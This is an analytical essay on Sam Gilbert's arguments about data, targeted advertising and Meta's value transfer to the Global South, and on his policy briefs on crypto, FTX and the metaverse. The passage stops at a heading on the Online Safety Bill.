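# Sam Gilbert on data, effective altruism, longtermism and technology governance

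## Gilbert's career and the argument of "Good Data"

Sam Gilbert is an entrepreneur and researcher who writes about the economics and politics of digital technology. He is an affiliated researcher at the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, which is part of the University of Cambridge. His book *Good Data: An Optimist's Guide to Our Digital Future* came out in April 2021. It defends the large-scale use of personal data, including for advertising, when most popular writing on the subject called for less of it. Gilbert bought online advertising for a living before he began writing about it, unlike most academics in the field. The book led to a public debate at the Royal Statistical Society, *Good data; bad data?* (2022). He has since written on crypto, the metaverse, online safety and generative AI (AI systems that produce new text, images, audio, video or code).

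Before Cambridge, Gilbert worked in consumer finance and marketing. According to his Bennett Institute profile, *Sam Gilbert*, he was head of consumer finance at the bank Santander and head of strategy and development at the data company Experian. He then became the first employee and chief marketing officer of the insurer ManyPets, formerly Bought By Many. Steven Mendel and Guy Farley founded the company, though some accounts wrongly call Gilbert a co-founder. He joined in 2012, according to Bought By Many's staff page. He has a first degree in Modern History and English from Oxford and a master's in International Relations and Politics from Cambridge.

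### How targeted advertising works

Targeted advertising, which critics call surveillance advertising, shows each person online ads based on interests inferred from data about what they do online. The older alternative, contextual advertising, matches ads to the content of the page, so every reader of an article on hill walking might see the same ad for boots.

In *An optimist's view* (2022), an episode of the human rights podcast The Rights Track, Gilbert explains how targeted advertising works. When someone searches for a flannel shirt and looks at one in an online shop, the search engine and the shop both log the activity. Other companies combine such records from many sources. The simplest use of them is retargeting, in which an ad for the same shirt appears in the shopper's Facebook feed the next day. Gilbert doubts that retargeting bothers many people much. He accepts that it is more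 contentious to use machine-learning algorithms to predict from the accumulated data what a person might want to buy, including things that person has never considered.

When there is space for an ad, advertisers bid in an automatic auction to show one to a person predicted to be interested, and the amount they bid depends on how good the prediction is. Suppose an insurer makes £30 on each new policy (the figures are invented) and pays for each click on its ad. If one in a hundred clicks leads to a sale, a click is worth 30p to the insurer. If better data raise that to one in twenty, a click is worth £1.50. The insurer can now outbid companies with nothing relevant to sell, and it spends less on people who were never going to buy. Rivals with equally good data will push the price up, so the platform that runs the auction gets part of the gain.

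Gilbert's favourite economic argument is that Google and Facebook let small businesses find customers who once went to companies that could afford television advertising. A television campaign costs a great deal before it brings in any customers, whereas a small company can buy clicks a few pounds at a time.

### What he thinks the critics get wrong

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, popularised the opposing view in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Current Affairs' *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'* (2021) quotes her definition of surveillance capitalism, in which companies treat people's experience as "free raw material" and turn it into data about their behaviour. In Gilbert's summary, the theory charges that tech companies take something from individuals for private gain and that the watching itself violates people's rights.

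Gilbert agrees that the big tech companies hold a worrying amount of power, but he thinks Zuboff's followers are wrong about where that power lies. He describes the power of algorithms over individual decisions as theoretical, and worries more about the power that platforms give their users, which he and Amanda Greene, a philosopher at University College London, call "empowering power". In 2010 and 2011 commentators celebrated Facebook and Twitter for helping protesters against repressive regimes; a few years later, in Myanmar, the same kind of power had disastrous consequences for the Rohingya. Gilbert told The Rights Track that this power troubles him morally more than the companies' market position does. He therefore wants stronger rules for the tech sector that focus much more on harm to people online than on the collection of data or its use in advertising.

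He also thinks that strict privacy rules can entrench large companies. In the Bennett Institute's *Even annoying ads can be good for us* (2021), he said that targeting makes it easier for start-ups and local businesses to compete with incumbents, so a rule that makes targeting harder hurts a start-up more than an incumbent that can afford television advertising. Rory Cellan-Jones, then the BBC's technology correspondent, concluded more broadly, in an endorsement on the *Sam Gilbert* page of Gilbert's literary agent, Jonathan Conway, that too much attention to privacy may strengthen the tech giants. Gilbert's distinction between data that a platform uses internally and data that flows out of it suggests how this could happen. A ban on sharing would leave Google with everything it learns from its own services but cut off smaller companies that relied on data from elsewhere.

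This second version of the argument is weaker than the first. A start-up that finds its customers through Facebook pays Facebook for them, so targeting can hurt the old insurers while strengthening the platform. Gilbert replies that Facebook may be a monopolist in encrypted messaging but has plenty of competitors in selling advertising space. The argument also depends heavily on the rule, because a limit on what a platform could do with its own users' data would not favour the platform in the way a ban on sharing data would.

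Gilbert's most concrete example of privacy's downsides comes from investigations of human rights abuses. Investigators rely on public videos and posts, and some have found that tech companies remove this material, partly to avoid accusations of infringing privacy. The law professor Orly Lobel makes a related case in *The Problem With Too Much Data Privacy* (2022), arguing that too much privacy, like too little, can hinder the use of information for progressive ends.

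### Putting data to public use

In the positive half of the book, Gilbert argues for putting more data from citizens, companies and governments into the public domain. In *Should Governments Be Data-Optimists?*, an essay summarising the book, he accepts that openness carries real privacy risks but holds that the public benefits outweigh them. He calls his optimism conditional, a term he takes from the economist Paul Romer. A blindly optimistic child hopes her parents will build her a tree house, while a conditionally optimistic child thinks she could build one herself if she had tools, friends and the right tree.

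One of his main examples is Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard under the economist Raj Chetty. The group used de-identified American tax records to follow people's incomes over a long period and study social mobility and inequality. Gilbert thinks this kind of work has barely begun. The example shows the value of data that a government already holds. It is weaker support for openness, because letting researchers study tax files with the names removed is a much smaller step than publishing them. Another of his examples, the travel app Citymapper, uses data about public transport rather than individuals, so it doesn't raise the same privacy problem.

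Search data is the example Gilbert knows best. *Using Google data for policy research* (Gilbert, 2019) describes how, at Bought By Many, he studied what people typed into Google and found unmet demand for insurance among owners of particular dog breeds, such as pugs and cockapoos. The company built its products around such gaps. Gilbert proposes that social scientists use the same method. He and the publisher SAGE found 265 peer-reviewed articles that used search data, many of them on public health but hardly any in sociology, psychology or political science.

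The pandemic gave Gilbert a stronger case. Bill Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, and his team built a model that predicted Covid cases from symptom searches. Gilbert's *In a pandemic, what use is Google?* (June 2020) put the model's lead over official case numbers at up to 14 days; by 2022 he was quoting 17. Searches about loss of smell were among the best predictors. Lampos's team could see the link by mid-March 2020, but Public Health England did not acknowledge the symptom until 18 May.

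Gilbert addresses two obvious worries about this method. The first is that people may search for a symptom because it is in the news, so Lampos's model adjusts statistically for media coverage. The second is that Google Flu Trends, the first well-known tool of this kind, failed to predict the peak of the 2013 flu season. Gilbert concludes that search data should supplement other methods and never replace them, which seems right, though it is a more modest claim than the book's publicity suggests.

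Gilbert has also tested the idea in his own research. In *Subjective well-being during the 2020–21 global coronavirus pandemic*, Foa, Fabian and Gilbert (2022) tried to separate the effect of lockdowns on people's mood from the effect of the pandemic. They used weekly YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people in Great Britain and Google Trends data from six English-speaking countries. Searches tracked negative moods reasonably well but positive moods hardly at all, so they built an index from the searches about negative moods. The index had a correlation of 0.92 with the survey answers. Negative mood rose with Covid deaths. It was also high when lockdowns began, but returned to its baseline within one to three weeks. Foa, Fabian and Gilbert do not claim that lockdowns caused the recovery, because outbreaks and lockdowns arrive together, and they could not rule out that people cheered up because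 they had begun to break the rules.

An earlier version, Foa, Gilbert and Fabian's *Happiness under Lockdown* (2020), came out a few months before the book and was bolder, associating lockdowns mostly with improvements in well-being. Other researchers using Google Trends reached gloomier conclusions. In the study behind *How Google searches reveal the hidden cost of lockdown* (2021), European searches for boredom were up 93 per cent on the same period of 2019, those for loneliness 40 per cent and those for worry 27 per cent. A comparison with 2019 cannot separate the effects of lockdown from those of the pandemic, and according to Warwick Business School's *Google searches for boredom, loneliness and worry rose in lockdown*, the data stop in April 2020. The loneliness figure is also questionable, because when Foa and colleagues compared searches with YouGov survey responses, they found essentially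 no correlation (0.01) between searches about loneliness and the loneliness people reported.

### Reception and the main objection

Reviewers with no connection to Gilbert disagreed sharply about the book. In *Book Review*, the blogger Terence Eden (2021) disliked almost everything except the section on finding business opportunities in search data. He thought the book offered little research beyond personal anecdote, was naively enthusiastic about predictive policing, and treated ethnic slaughter in Myanmar as an engineering problem. Finlayson (2021), another blogger, thought Gilbert had not tried to deny the harm in Myanmar. The book persuaded her that her data could serve worthy causes, but she still wanted tighter regulation of the tech giants.

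The economist Diane Coyle chose *Good Data* as one of her five books in *The Best Economics Books of 2021*, an interview with Benedict King. She told King that she was Gilbert's colleague at the Bennett Institute, and she had already endorsed the book, so her praise counts for less than her reservation. She was "a bit less confident" than Gilbert that data would improve society, because that depends on rules about who may use which data and when, and those rules did not yet exist.

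Eden accuses Gilbert of contradicting himself by calling Facebook's targeting amazingly powerful and the fears about it overblown. According to Eden, Gilbert replies that targeting works on people in aggregate and not on individuals. This defence has more merit than Eden allows, because an advertiser can profit enormously from a weak influence over many people. In the insurance example above, better data multiplied the value of a click by five, even though 95 of every 100 people who clicked still bought nothing. The defence is weaker where the few who respond can be seriously harmed, as with gambling advertisements.

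Eden also reads the book as the self-justification of a man who made money from other people's data. Gilbert did build his career on data-driven marketing, and he openly told The Rights Track that his idea of good data comes from 18 years in commercial jobs. That background lets him explain an ad auction better than most of its critics can, and it doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it does affect how far to rely on his word. Anyone can check his claims about search data against Google Trends. His claim that targeting helps small companies relies more on his own experience at a start-up that succeeded. Companies that spent their money on Facebook ads and folded would be just as relevant.

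The most serious objection would stand whatever Gilbert's motives were. Huq (2022), in *The Public Trust in Data*, argues that the gains from personal data go to the companies best placed to exploit it, while society at large bears the loss of privacy, the economic exploitation and the damage to democracy. The philosopher Carissa Véliz would end the trade in such data altogether. In *We need to stop the data economy*, she argues that anyone who holds personal data should have a duty to use it only in the interest of the person it describes, as a doctor or lawyer must.

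Gilbert argues that the risks are real but the public benefits are larger, and that regulators should target the harms directly. That is a reasonable answer to Huq if the benefits are as large and as widely shared as Gilbert believes. It doesn't really answer Véliz, who holds that a public benefit cannot replace the consent of the person whose data a company took. Gilbert's best examples also don't depend on targeted advertising, since tax records and bus timetables would exist without it. Search data is a partial exception, because advertising pays for the search engine. In *Good Data*, a November 2021 talk at Jesus College, Cambridge, Gilbert also asked whether targeted advertising itself might contribute to global justice.

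## Who gains from targeted advertising: the case of Meta

Three years later, Gilbert (2024) answered in a two-part essay, *Good Surveillance?*, that it does, though only by accident. He argues that targeted advertising shifts tens of billions of dollars of value a year from rich countries to the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). His example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and he thinks the argument also applies to Google.

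Gilbert lists three objections to targeted advertising. The first two, familiar from Zuboff, are that it violates privacy and that it extracts value from users, whom critics liken to serfs. The third is that advertisers can use the data to find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses. These objections have been influential in Europe. The European Parliament recommended phasing out and eventually banning targeted advertising, and Norway's data protection authority temporarily banned Meta's.

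In *Good surveillance?*, the fuller version he wrote for the journal Intermedia, Gilbert sets aside whether the data collection violates a right so basic that no benefit could justify it. He assumes that utilitarianism, which judges a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare, is at least plausible. Rather than rebut each objection, he argues that the critics have counted only users in rich countries. Facebook has more users in India (315 million) than in the United States (175 million), and more in Egypt (42 million) than in Germany (25 million). Nine of its ten largest national markets are in the Global South.

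### How Gilbert reaches $51.5 billion

Advertisers pay much more to reach a German than an Egyptian, because the German has more to spend. Meta gives both the same service. The political theorist David Runciman, whom Gilbert quotes, calls the result "inadvertent advantages for the disadvantaged".

To put a number on these advantages, Gilbert borrows an idea from people who want users to pay for social media directly. They often suggest a fee equal to Meta's revenue per user, which is its revenue for the year divided by its number of users. Gilbert treats that figure as a rough measure of what the service is worth to each user. Here is his calculation for 2021:

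| Region | Revenue ($bn) | Average users (m) | Revenue per user | Gain or loss per user | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | 51.5 | 255 | $202.12 | −$158.52 | −40.4 |
| Europe | 29.1 | 411 | $70.78 | −$27.18 | −11.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 26.7 | 1,158 | $23.09 | +$20.51 | +23.8 |
| Rest of World | 10.6 | 881 | $12.02 | +$31.58 | +27.8 |
| Worldwide | 117.9 | 2,705 | $43.60 | 0 | 0 |

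On this reasoning, everyone receives a service worth $43.60, but a user in the Rest of World region (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East) brings in only $12.02 and so gains $31.58. Egypt's 42 million users would gain about $1.3 billion. Gilbert puts the total gain for the two poorer regions at about $51.5 billion, slightly more than the $47.8 billion the US government spent on overseas aid that year.

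Asia-Pacific and Rest of World had 75 per cent of Meta's users but brought in 32 per cent of its revenue. If their share of revenue had matched their share of users, they would have brought in about $89 billion instead of $37 billion, and Gilbert's transfer is the difference between those two figures.

### Checking the figures

Gilbert worked out the per-user figures himself from Meta's accounts, and he used the wrong regional revenues. Meta sorts these revenues by the advertiser's address, as it explains in its 2023 annual report, which repeats the 2021 numbers. Revenue from a Chinese clothing company that advertises to Americans therefore counts towards Asia-Pacific. In 2021, advertisers in China supplied $7.59 billion of that region's $26.7 billion, although China blocks Facebook.

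Meta also sorts its revenue by where users are when they see the ads, which is what Gilbert needed. The report gives both sets of figures for the whole of 2022. Applying his calculation to that year gives a transfer of $49.8 billion using advertisers' addresses and $53.3 billion using users' locations, so his mistake probably led him to understate his case.

His average of 2,705 million users also looks too low. Meta had 2,912 million users at the end of 2021, and he seems to have averaged that with the figure from two years earlier (2.5 billion) instead of one year earlier (2.8 billion). Correcting this lowers worldwide revenue per user to about $41 and makes little difference to the total.

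Adjusting for duplicate accounts, by contrast, lowers the estimated transfer. In its *Form 10-Q* (2021), a quarterly report to investors, Facebook estimated that about 11 per cent of its accounts were duplicates, with a meaningfully higher rate in developing markets such as the Philippines and Vietnam. An equal rate everywhere wouldn't change the transfer, which depends only on each region's share of users. But if the rate were 14 per cent in the two poorer regions and 3 per cent in the two richer ones (an invented split), the transfer would fall to about $49 billion.

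Gilbert's regions also match the Global South only roughly. Asia-Pacific includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, and Rest of World includes the Gulf states. These countries are rich, but they fit Gilbert's definition of the Global South as Latin America, Asia, Africa and Oceania. Excluding Japan would reduce the transfer only if Japanese users brought in less revenue per person than the worldwide average, and Meta doesn't publish revenue for Japanese users. I don't expect any of these corrections to change the order of magnitude.

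### Whether the transfer is real

The more serious difficulty is that revenue per user measures what a person's attention is worth to advertisers, which may have little to do with what Facebook is worth to that person. If American and Canadian advertisers had paid twice as much for the same ads in 2021, worldwide revenue per user would have risen to about $63, and Egypt's gain from $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion, without anyone in Egypt receiving anything new.

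The true value could be higher or lower than Gilbert's figure. A shopkeeper who finds her customers through Facebook may get far more than $43.60 a year from it, while someone who opens it twice a month may get far less. Gilbert admits that the value of free digital services is notoriously hard to measure. His proxy is a good reply to critics who would themselves charge users $43.60, since they can hardly say that the service is worth less. But it doesn't support the comparison with foreign aid, because nobody in Egypt can spend the $1.3 billion the way a government can spend aid, for example on vaccines.

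Gilbert anticipates a different objection, that Meta earns more in some markets than in others but subsidises nobody. He replies by dividing Meta's $71.2 billion of costs equally among its users, which comes to $26.32 each. On that basis, Meta lost $3.23 per user in Asia-Pacific and $14.29 in its Rest of World region. He adds that the real cost of serving the Global South may be higher, because Meta has invested in cell towers and submarine cables.

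This doesn't show a subsidy, because most of those costs have little to do with how many Egyptians use Facebook. According to Meta's accounts, delivering its products, including running data centres, cost only $22.6 billion. Research and development cost $24.7 billion, part of it for virtual-reality hardware, marketing and sales $14.0 billion, and administration, including legal costs, $9.8 billion. Gilbert calls his result gross profit, but gross profit normally deducts only the cost of delivery, which was about $8.37 per user. If that cost was the same everywhere, Meta made $14.72 per user in Asia-Pacific and $3.65 per user in Rest of World, or about $3.2 billion in total from Rest of World. Meta would lose money there only if serving each user cost over 44 per cent more than the average.

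Runciman's more modest point still holds. Advertisers in rich countries paid for most of the work of building Facebook, and people in poor countries use it for free. That is a real benefit, but Meta can provide it at a profit, and its size is unknown.

### Utilitarianism and Rawls

Gilbert's main argument is utilitarian, but he suggests that Meta's business might also count as distributive justice under the difference principle of the American philosopher John Rawls. The principle allows inequalities only if they most benefit the worst off. However, Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, so a follower of Rawls would first have to settle whether Meta's data collection infringes a basic liberty. Gilbert has put that question aside.

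Rawls also meant the difference principle for the institutions of a single society and later declined to extend it to the whole world, though some of his followers do. The worst-off people in the world often have no internet connection, so they gain little from Facebook directly. Most importantly, targeted advertising satisfies the principle only if it leaves the worst off better placed than they would be under any alternative, including a free Facebook with some other kind of advertising, so it isn't enough to show that it helps poor users more than rich ones.

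The utilitarian argument is stronger. A given gain matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, which supports Gilbert's case, but a utilitarian must also count the harms, and some may be worse in the Global South. In *Algorithmic Advertising as a Wicked Problem* (2025), Ng reports research by José González Cabañas and colleagues on the interests that Facebook assigns to its users for advertising. In November 2020, Facebook had labelled 250,000 users in Saudi Arabia, where gay sex is punishable by death, as interested in homosexuality. The researchers thought an attacker could cheaply identify people with such labels through something like a phishing attack. In January 2022, Facebook began removing advertisers' option to target topics that people may find sensitive. Ng cites no case of anyone using the labels to find a victim, so this is evidence of a risk, though a much graver one than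 seeing repeated ads for the same product.

Gilbert accepts that users in the Global South would share in any freedom gained by restricting data collection, and might gain more in total because there are more of them. But he thinks targeted advertising doesn't seriously compromise anyone's freedom, so the gain would be small. He says he is in the minority on this and doesn't expect to convert the majority. His conclusion depends much more on his view of targeted advertising than on the $51.5 billion.

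### What would replace targeted advertising

In the second part of *Good Surveillance?*, Gilbert (2024) asks what Meta would do if the EU or the United States banned targeted advertising. He doubts that shareholders would accept contextual advertising, because it would bring in less money. He expects Meta to extend the subscription it launched in Europe in November 2023 instead, which then cost between €120 and €156 a year.

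A flat fee at that level would price out hundreds of millions of people. Relative to income, even $43.60 a year would be 32 times more expensive for the average Indian than for the average American. Meta could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does. A standard Netflix plan costs $37 a year in Pakistan and $243 in Switzerland, but Netflix's customers are still mostly in rich countries. Gilbert concludes that Facebook would become a platform for the affluent, though he concedes that a video service is an imperfect comparison.

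He is less critical of a "freemium" rule, which would require platforms to let people pay to avoid ads and tracking. Meta would probably keep a basic free version and reserve some features for subscribers, much as X (formerly Twitter) has done. Subscribers might then subsidise everyone else, which would preserve some of the benefit to poor countries, but rich and poor users would no longer get the same product. Gilbert therefore wants lawmakers to consider the effects on the Global South and not to ban targeted advertising outright.

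He concludes too quickly that a ban would lead to a subscription. Shareholders may dislike contextual advertising, but in a country where few people can pay a fee, they would prefer it to having hardly any users. A European ban also wouldn't require Meta to change anything in Egypt. Meta already offers its subscription only in some regions, and if it makes money on Egyptian users now, earning less from Germans would give it no reason to drop them.

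Wells (2025) argues for contextual advertising in *Privacy Without Paying*, a report for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group. He compares it with letting people subscribe to particular advertisers and with offering them a choice between paying and seeing ads that don't rely on tracking. He thinks contextual advertising is the most likely of the three to reduce harm while keeping Meta's services free, and that it could make Meta more profitable by cutting costs. He points to publishers in Scandinavia and the Netherlands who already use it, and cites early reports that 96 per cent of American users opted out of tracking when Apple gave them the choice.

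Wells's evidence from publishers doesn't transfer easily to a social network. Advertisers can match an ad to the subject of a newspaper article, but a Facebook feed mixes subjects and might put a cousin's wedding above a clip about football. Meta also uses data about people's behaviour to choose what appears in the feed, so matching ads to those posts would bring back much of the targeting indirectly. That would protect Meta's revenue but do little to satisfy people worried about privacy.

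Apple's change gives some idea of how much revenue Meta would lose if it had less data. Meta told investors that the change, made in 2021, had reduced the budgets advertisers were willing to commit. Its advertising revenue fell by 1 per cent in 2022, then rose by 16 per cent in 2023 to $131.9 billion. This suggests that Meta can adapt to losing some data, though it doesn't test contextual advertising, because Meta kept the data from its own apps. Meta also has room to earn less, since in 2021 its revenue could have fallen by almost 40 per cent before it made an operating loss.

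European courts and regulators have been moving Meta towards a free service that uses less data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta couldn't justify its profiling as necessary to its contract with users or as a legitimate interest. In 2024 the court added that Facebook couldn't use all the personal data it obtained to target advertising without limiting which types it used and for how long. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because people who refused tracking had to pay, rather than being offered an equivalent free version that used less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer EU users a choice of less personalised ads from January 2026.

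Britain was more lenient with Meta. In March 2025 Meta settled a case brought by the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll by agreeing to stop using her data to target ads at her. Wells thinks other British users may now demand the same. That September Meta announced a British subscription starting at £2.99 a month, which the UK's data protection regulator welcomed. This is close to the freemium rule Gilbert was prepared to tolerate. He didn't consider the option the EU requires, free access with less targeting, which doesn't price anyone out.

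### What would make Meta's power legitimate

In his essay, Gilbert doesn't consider whether social networks do more good than harm. He treats them as at least morally neutral because nobody seriously proposes to prohibit them. This is a weak reason, since governments tolerate many things that do harm on balance. Amanda Greene and Gilbert address the power of these companies more directly in a philosophy paper, *Social Media and Mass Empowerment* (2024), where they ask how a company like Meta could come to hold its power legitimately.

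Greene and Gilbert argue that the two usual models of power, sovereign and structural, don't account for how much digital companies empower their users. Sovereign power is roughly that of a ruler who gives orders and enforces them. Structural power works through social arrangements that widen or narrow people's options without anyone giving an order. Meta provides a versatile system with very few rules about what it is for, and people use it to create new powers and institutions.

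Their explanation draws on two philosophers. John Searle held that institutions exist because people collectively recognise them, as a banknote is money because everyone treats it as money. H. L. A. Hart pointed out that some laws give people new abilities, such as making a will, while others forbid things. In a Facebook group where neighbours sell furniture, for example, Facebook lets the organiser remove members. Over time, the neighbours may come to take disputes to the organiser, accept exclusion as a punishment and expect sellers to honour their posted prices. They have then created a small market with rules and a judge, which nobody at Meta designed. Mass empowerment is this kind of process among billions of people. A militia can use the same tools, and because the tools suit so many purposes, the company can't steer what people do with them.

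Greene and Gilbert propose treating the company as a custodian, responsible for the patterns of empowerment it sustains. But it is hard to see how anyone can be responsible for something they can't control. One possible reply is that a custodian need not foresee every use but must act once a pattern becomes visible. In Myanmar, that would mean judging Facebook by what it did after people began using it to incite violence against the Rohingya. Someone would still have to decide when a custodian has failed. *Platform Legitimacy Between Rights and Rule*, a 2026 article listed on PhilPeople, starts from that side of the problem and connects a platform's legitimacy to when public authorities may interfere with it.

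Gilbert's paper with Greene helps his case against banning targeted advertising, because if the worst harms come from what users do with their new powers, a ban would leave those harms in place. But the paper also makes his $51.5 billion harder to defend, since that figure counts every Facebook user in Myanmar as a beneficiary, regardless of what other people used Facebook to do there.

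## Policy briefs on crypto, the metaverse and online safety

In 2022, two years before his paper with Greene, Gilbert published papers on crypto, the metaverse and Britain's Online Safety Bill, along with several shorter posts. He was writing for the people who would have to regulate digital companies. The technologies and laws he covered were still developing, so later events are a fair test of his judgement.

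### Crypto and web3

*Crypto, Web3 and the Metaverse*, published by the Bennett Institute in March 2022, is a primer for policymakers. Gilbert had set out his main policy questions two months earlier in a blog post, *Policymakers, web3, and the metaverse* (2022). Crypto relies on blockchains, which are databases copied across many computers so that no single company controls the record. Bitcoin uses one to record who owns which coins. A non-fungible token (NFT) records who owns a particular digital item, such as a picture. Web3 is a proposed next version of the web in which payments, ownership and identity run on blockchains.

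The brief starts with the crypto movement's ideological origins, a subject Gilbert took up again in *Crypto populism* (2022). Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, designed it after the 2008 financial crisis and wrote a Times headline about a second bank bailout into its first block of data. Gilbert reads the headline as a protest against financial elites and the politicians who rescue them. He follows the scholar David Golumbia in tracing the movement's deeper roots to libertarianism. He also compares the movement with populism, because supporters of both blame inequality on corrupt elites, follow charismatic leaders on social media and prefer direct votes to elected representatives.

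The populist connection has lasted better than the libertarian one. Donald Trump promised to make America the "crypto capital of the world", and in July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (tokens pegged to an ordinary currency). The crypto movement set out to bypass governments and banks, but UnHerd (2026) describes this policy as a tool of national power, meant to keep the dollar dominant.

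In a January post, Gilbert asks whether web3 could weaken companies like Apple, Spotify and Uber, which take a large share of what other people earn through them. Its advocates want to replace such companies with distributed autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is a kind of digital cooperative whose rules are computer code on a blockchain, and whose members vote on anything the code doesn't settle. Uber's drivers, for example, would hold tokens that gave them votes and a share of the profits. Gilbert isn't sure what this would add to trade unions, or to services like Substack that already pay writers, but he thinks competition authorities might at least consider it. By June he was listing serious drawbacks. Nobody is responsible when a DAO goes wrong, and few members could ever read the code that governs them.

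His second question is whether NFTs and similar tokens give people a say or are the next mis-selling scandal. His example is the "fan tokens" that 24 clubs in Europe's top five football leagues had launched with a company called Socios. Fans had to buy Socios's own cryptocurrency, Chiliz, and exchange it for the club's tokens, which carried votes on matters such as goal celebrations and dressing-room artwork. They could also resell the tokens, at a price that might have risen or collapsed. The votes covered such trivial things that they were probably not what most buyers were paying for. Gilbert wants regulators to preserve the voting and prevent the harm to consumers. He leaves open whether they should treat NFTs as financial assets and how capital gains tax should apply.

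Gilbert is more positive about virtual goods. Gamers reportedly spent up to $93 billion a year on items such as outfits for their characters, but a game's developer can take these items away at any time. If the outfits were NFTs and games were compatible, players could move them between games, lend them or swap them. Gilbert thinks governments might want to promote this trade, while watching for new forms of gambling and global inequality. But an NFT would only prove that someone bought a helmet in Fortnite. The makers of Call of Duty would still have to build that helmet into their own game, and they have little reason to do that for a rival's customers.

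Gilbert's most useful advice was to look at who was promoting web3. Venture capital funds had more money than credible investments to put it in, and people who already held cryptocurrencies needed new buyers. He named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as one that was lobbying governments.

### FTX and the rules that followed

In November 2022 FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Navigating Crypto's House of Cards* (2022), confidence collapsed after reports that an affiliated company, Alameda Research, was relying on FTX's own token as collateral. The token had value only while people trusted FTX, so it was useless as security in a crisis. FTX had also let Alameda use its customers' deposits, and in 2023 a New York jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

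Gilbert had warned in January about ordinary consumers speculating, and in July about influencers who made wildly optimistic predictions. By then the cryptocurrency Terra-Luna had failed, and he thought the holdings of most of Britain's estimated 2.3 million crypto investors had collapsed in value. But his posts that year were about tokens and leaderless organisations, while FTX was a company whose chief executive misused other people's money. The relevant protection would have been ordinary financial rules about keeping customers' assets separate.

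Britain has been slow to introduce consumer protections for crypto. Since October 2023, companies promoting crypto to British consumers have had to give risk warnings and check that buyers understand the product. A full licensing regime, which covers exchanges, is not due to start until October 2027. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that a digital asset can count as property, which helps with ownership but does not address mis-selling.

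Aria Babu made a much more favourable case for web3 in *Web3*, a 2023 report for the think tank Policy Exchange. She argues that decentralisation promotes competition and protects freedom, because no single company can change the rules or shut people out. Blockchain transactions are public and settle instantly, so she thinks they often don't need the intermediaries that financial regulation was written for. She therefore wants regulators to aim for the same outcomes as in ordinary finance but use different rules. Her proposals include limited liability for members of DAOs and no new restrictions on "self-hosted wallets", in which people keep their own crypto.

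Babu has a good argument in FTX, since customers who had moved their coins to their own wallets didn't lose them in the bankruptcy. Terra-Luna is a harder case for her, because people could lose everything on it without trusting any exchange. Her economic case has also dated. She estimated that Britain could gain over 36,000 jobs, partly from firms leaving the United States to escape its regulators, but American policy has since become far friendlier to crypto. The people Babu thanks for advice include staff of the exchange Coinbase and of a16z crypto, part of Andreessen Horowitz. She takes sole responsibility for the conclusions, but these companies have the kind of interest Gilbert had told policymakers to look out for.

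### Who would profit from the metaverse

In June 2022 the French institute Ifri published Gilbert's *The Political Economy of the Metaverse*, also published in French as *L'économie politique du métavers*. He defines the metaverse as a virtual world that never stops or resets, has a developed economy, and is open to unlimited numbers of people using virtual reality. By that definition it didn't yet exist, and he thought it would take decades to build.

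One obstacle to the metaverse is that the computing work grows with roughly the square of the number of users, because each can interact with all the others. A hundred users make 4,950 possible pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million. The best software Gilbert knew of could handle at most 10,000 users, or 0.0002 per cent of the world's internet users. There were also no common technical standards, even for avatars.

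So Gilbert asked who would make money in the meantime. He thought the talk of a metaverse was mainly about growth in video games and office software. In games, he expected VR to keep players subscribed for longer and spending more, which would help companies like Microsoft, which was then buying the games publisher Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. He expected Microsoft to gain most in office software too. Remote workers were tired of video calls, and in a virtual office they could use body language and bump into colleagues. About 500,000 organisations already used Microsoft's Teams, so it had a ready market for its VR product, Mesh. Meta had a rival product, Horizon Workrooms, but far fewer business customers. Meta also had a strong motive to enter this market, because social media had little growth left and concern about privacy was putting pressure on its advertising.

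Gilbert expected Europe to gain little from the metaverse. President Macron had called for a "European metaverse", but only two European companies were among the world's 20 largest in video games. Macron's examples of promising start-ups were a maker of crypto wallets and a fantasy football game, neither of which involved VR. Gilbert thought ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print computer chips, was a more likely winner.

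In *Children, competition and the metaverse* (2022), written that August, he changed his emphasis, drawing on a book by the investor Matthew Ball to argue that regulators should worry less about Meta than about Apple, which makes the devices, runs the operating system and controls the App Store. He also judged Roblox, Unity, Epic Games and Nvidia better placed than Meta to dominate. He wrote that Apple extracted $73 billion from developers in 2020, which is almost certainly too high. That figure is close to outside estimates of total customer spending in the App Store that year, on which a 30 per cent commission would be about $22 billion.

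Gilbert's caution about timing has held up well. Bowles (2022) wrote in *Economic Opportunities in the Metaverse*, a paper for Meta, that the metaverse could add more than $3 trillion to global GDP by 2031. According to Meta's 2023 annual report, Reality Labs, its division for headsets and virtual worlds, lost $10.2 billion in 2021, $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023. The loss reached about $19 billion in 2025, though part of that was spent on smart glasses. In January 2026 Meta cut around a tenth of the division's staff.

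His prediction about virtual offices was the most clearly wrong. Many people kept working from home, as he expected, but they kept using ordinary video calls. Microsoft retired Mesh as a separate product in December 2025, and Meta closed Workrooms two months later. Nvidia and ASML prospered, but because of demand for AI chips rather than for virtual worlds.

He was more accurate about politics. He had warned that the metaverse might become a set of walled gardens run by the existing giants, with separate Western and Chinese branches. *A Tale of Two Metaverses* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2025) describes something close to this, with a closed consumer metaverse dominated by American companies and a closed industrial one dominated by Chinese companies. Britain's competition authority shared his concern about Apple, and in October 2025 it gave itself powers to impose special rules on Apple's mobile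 platform.

### The Online Safety Bill

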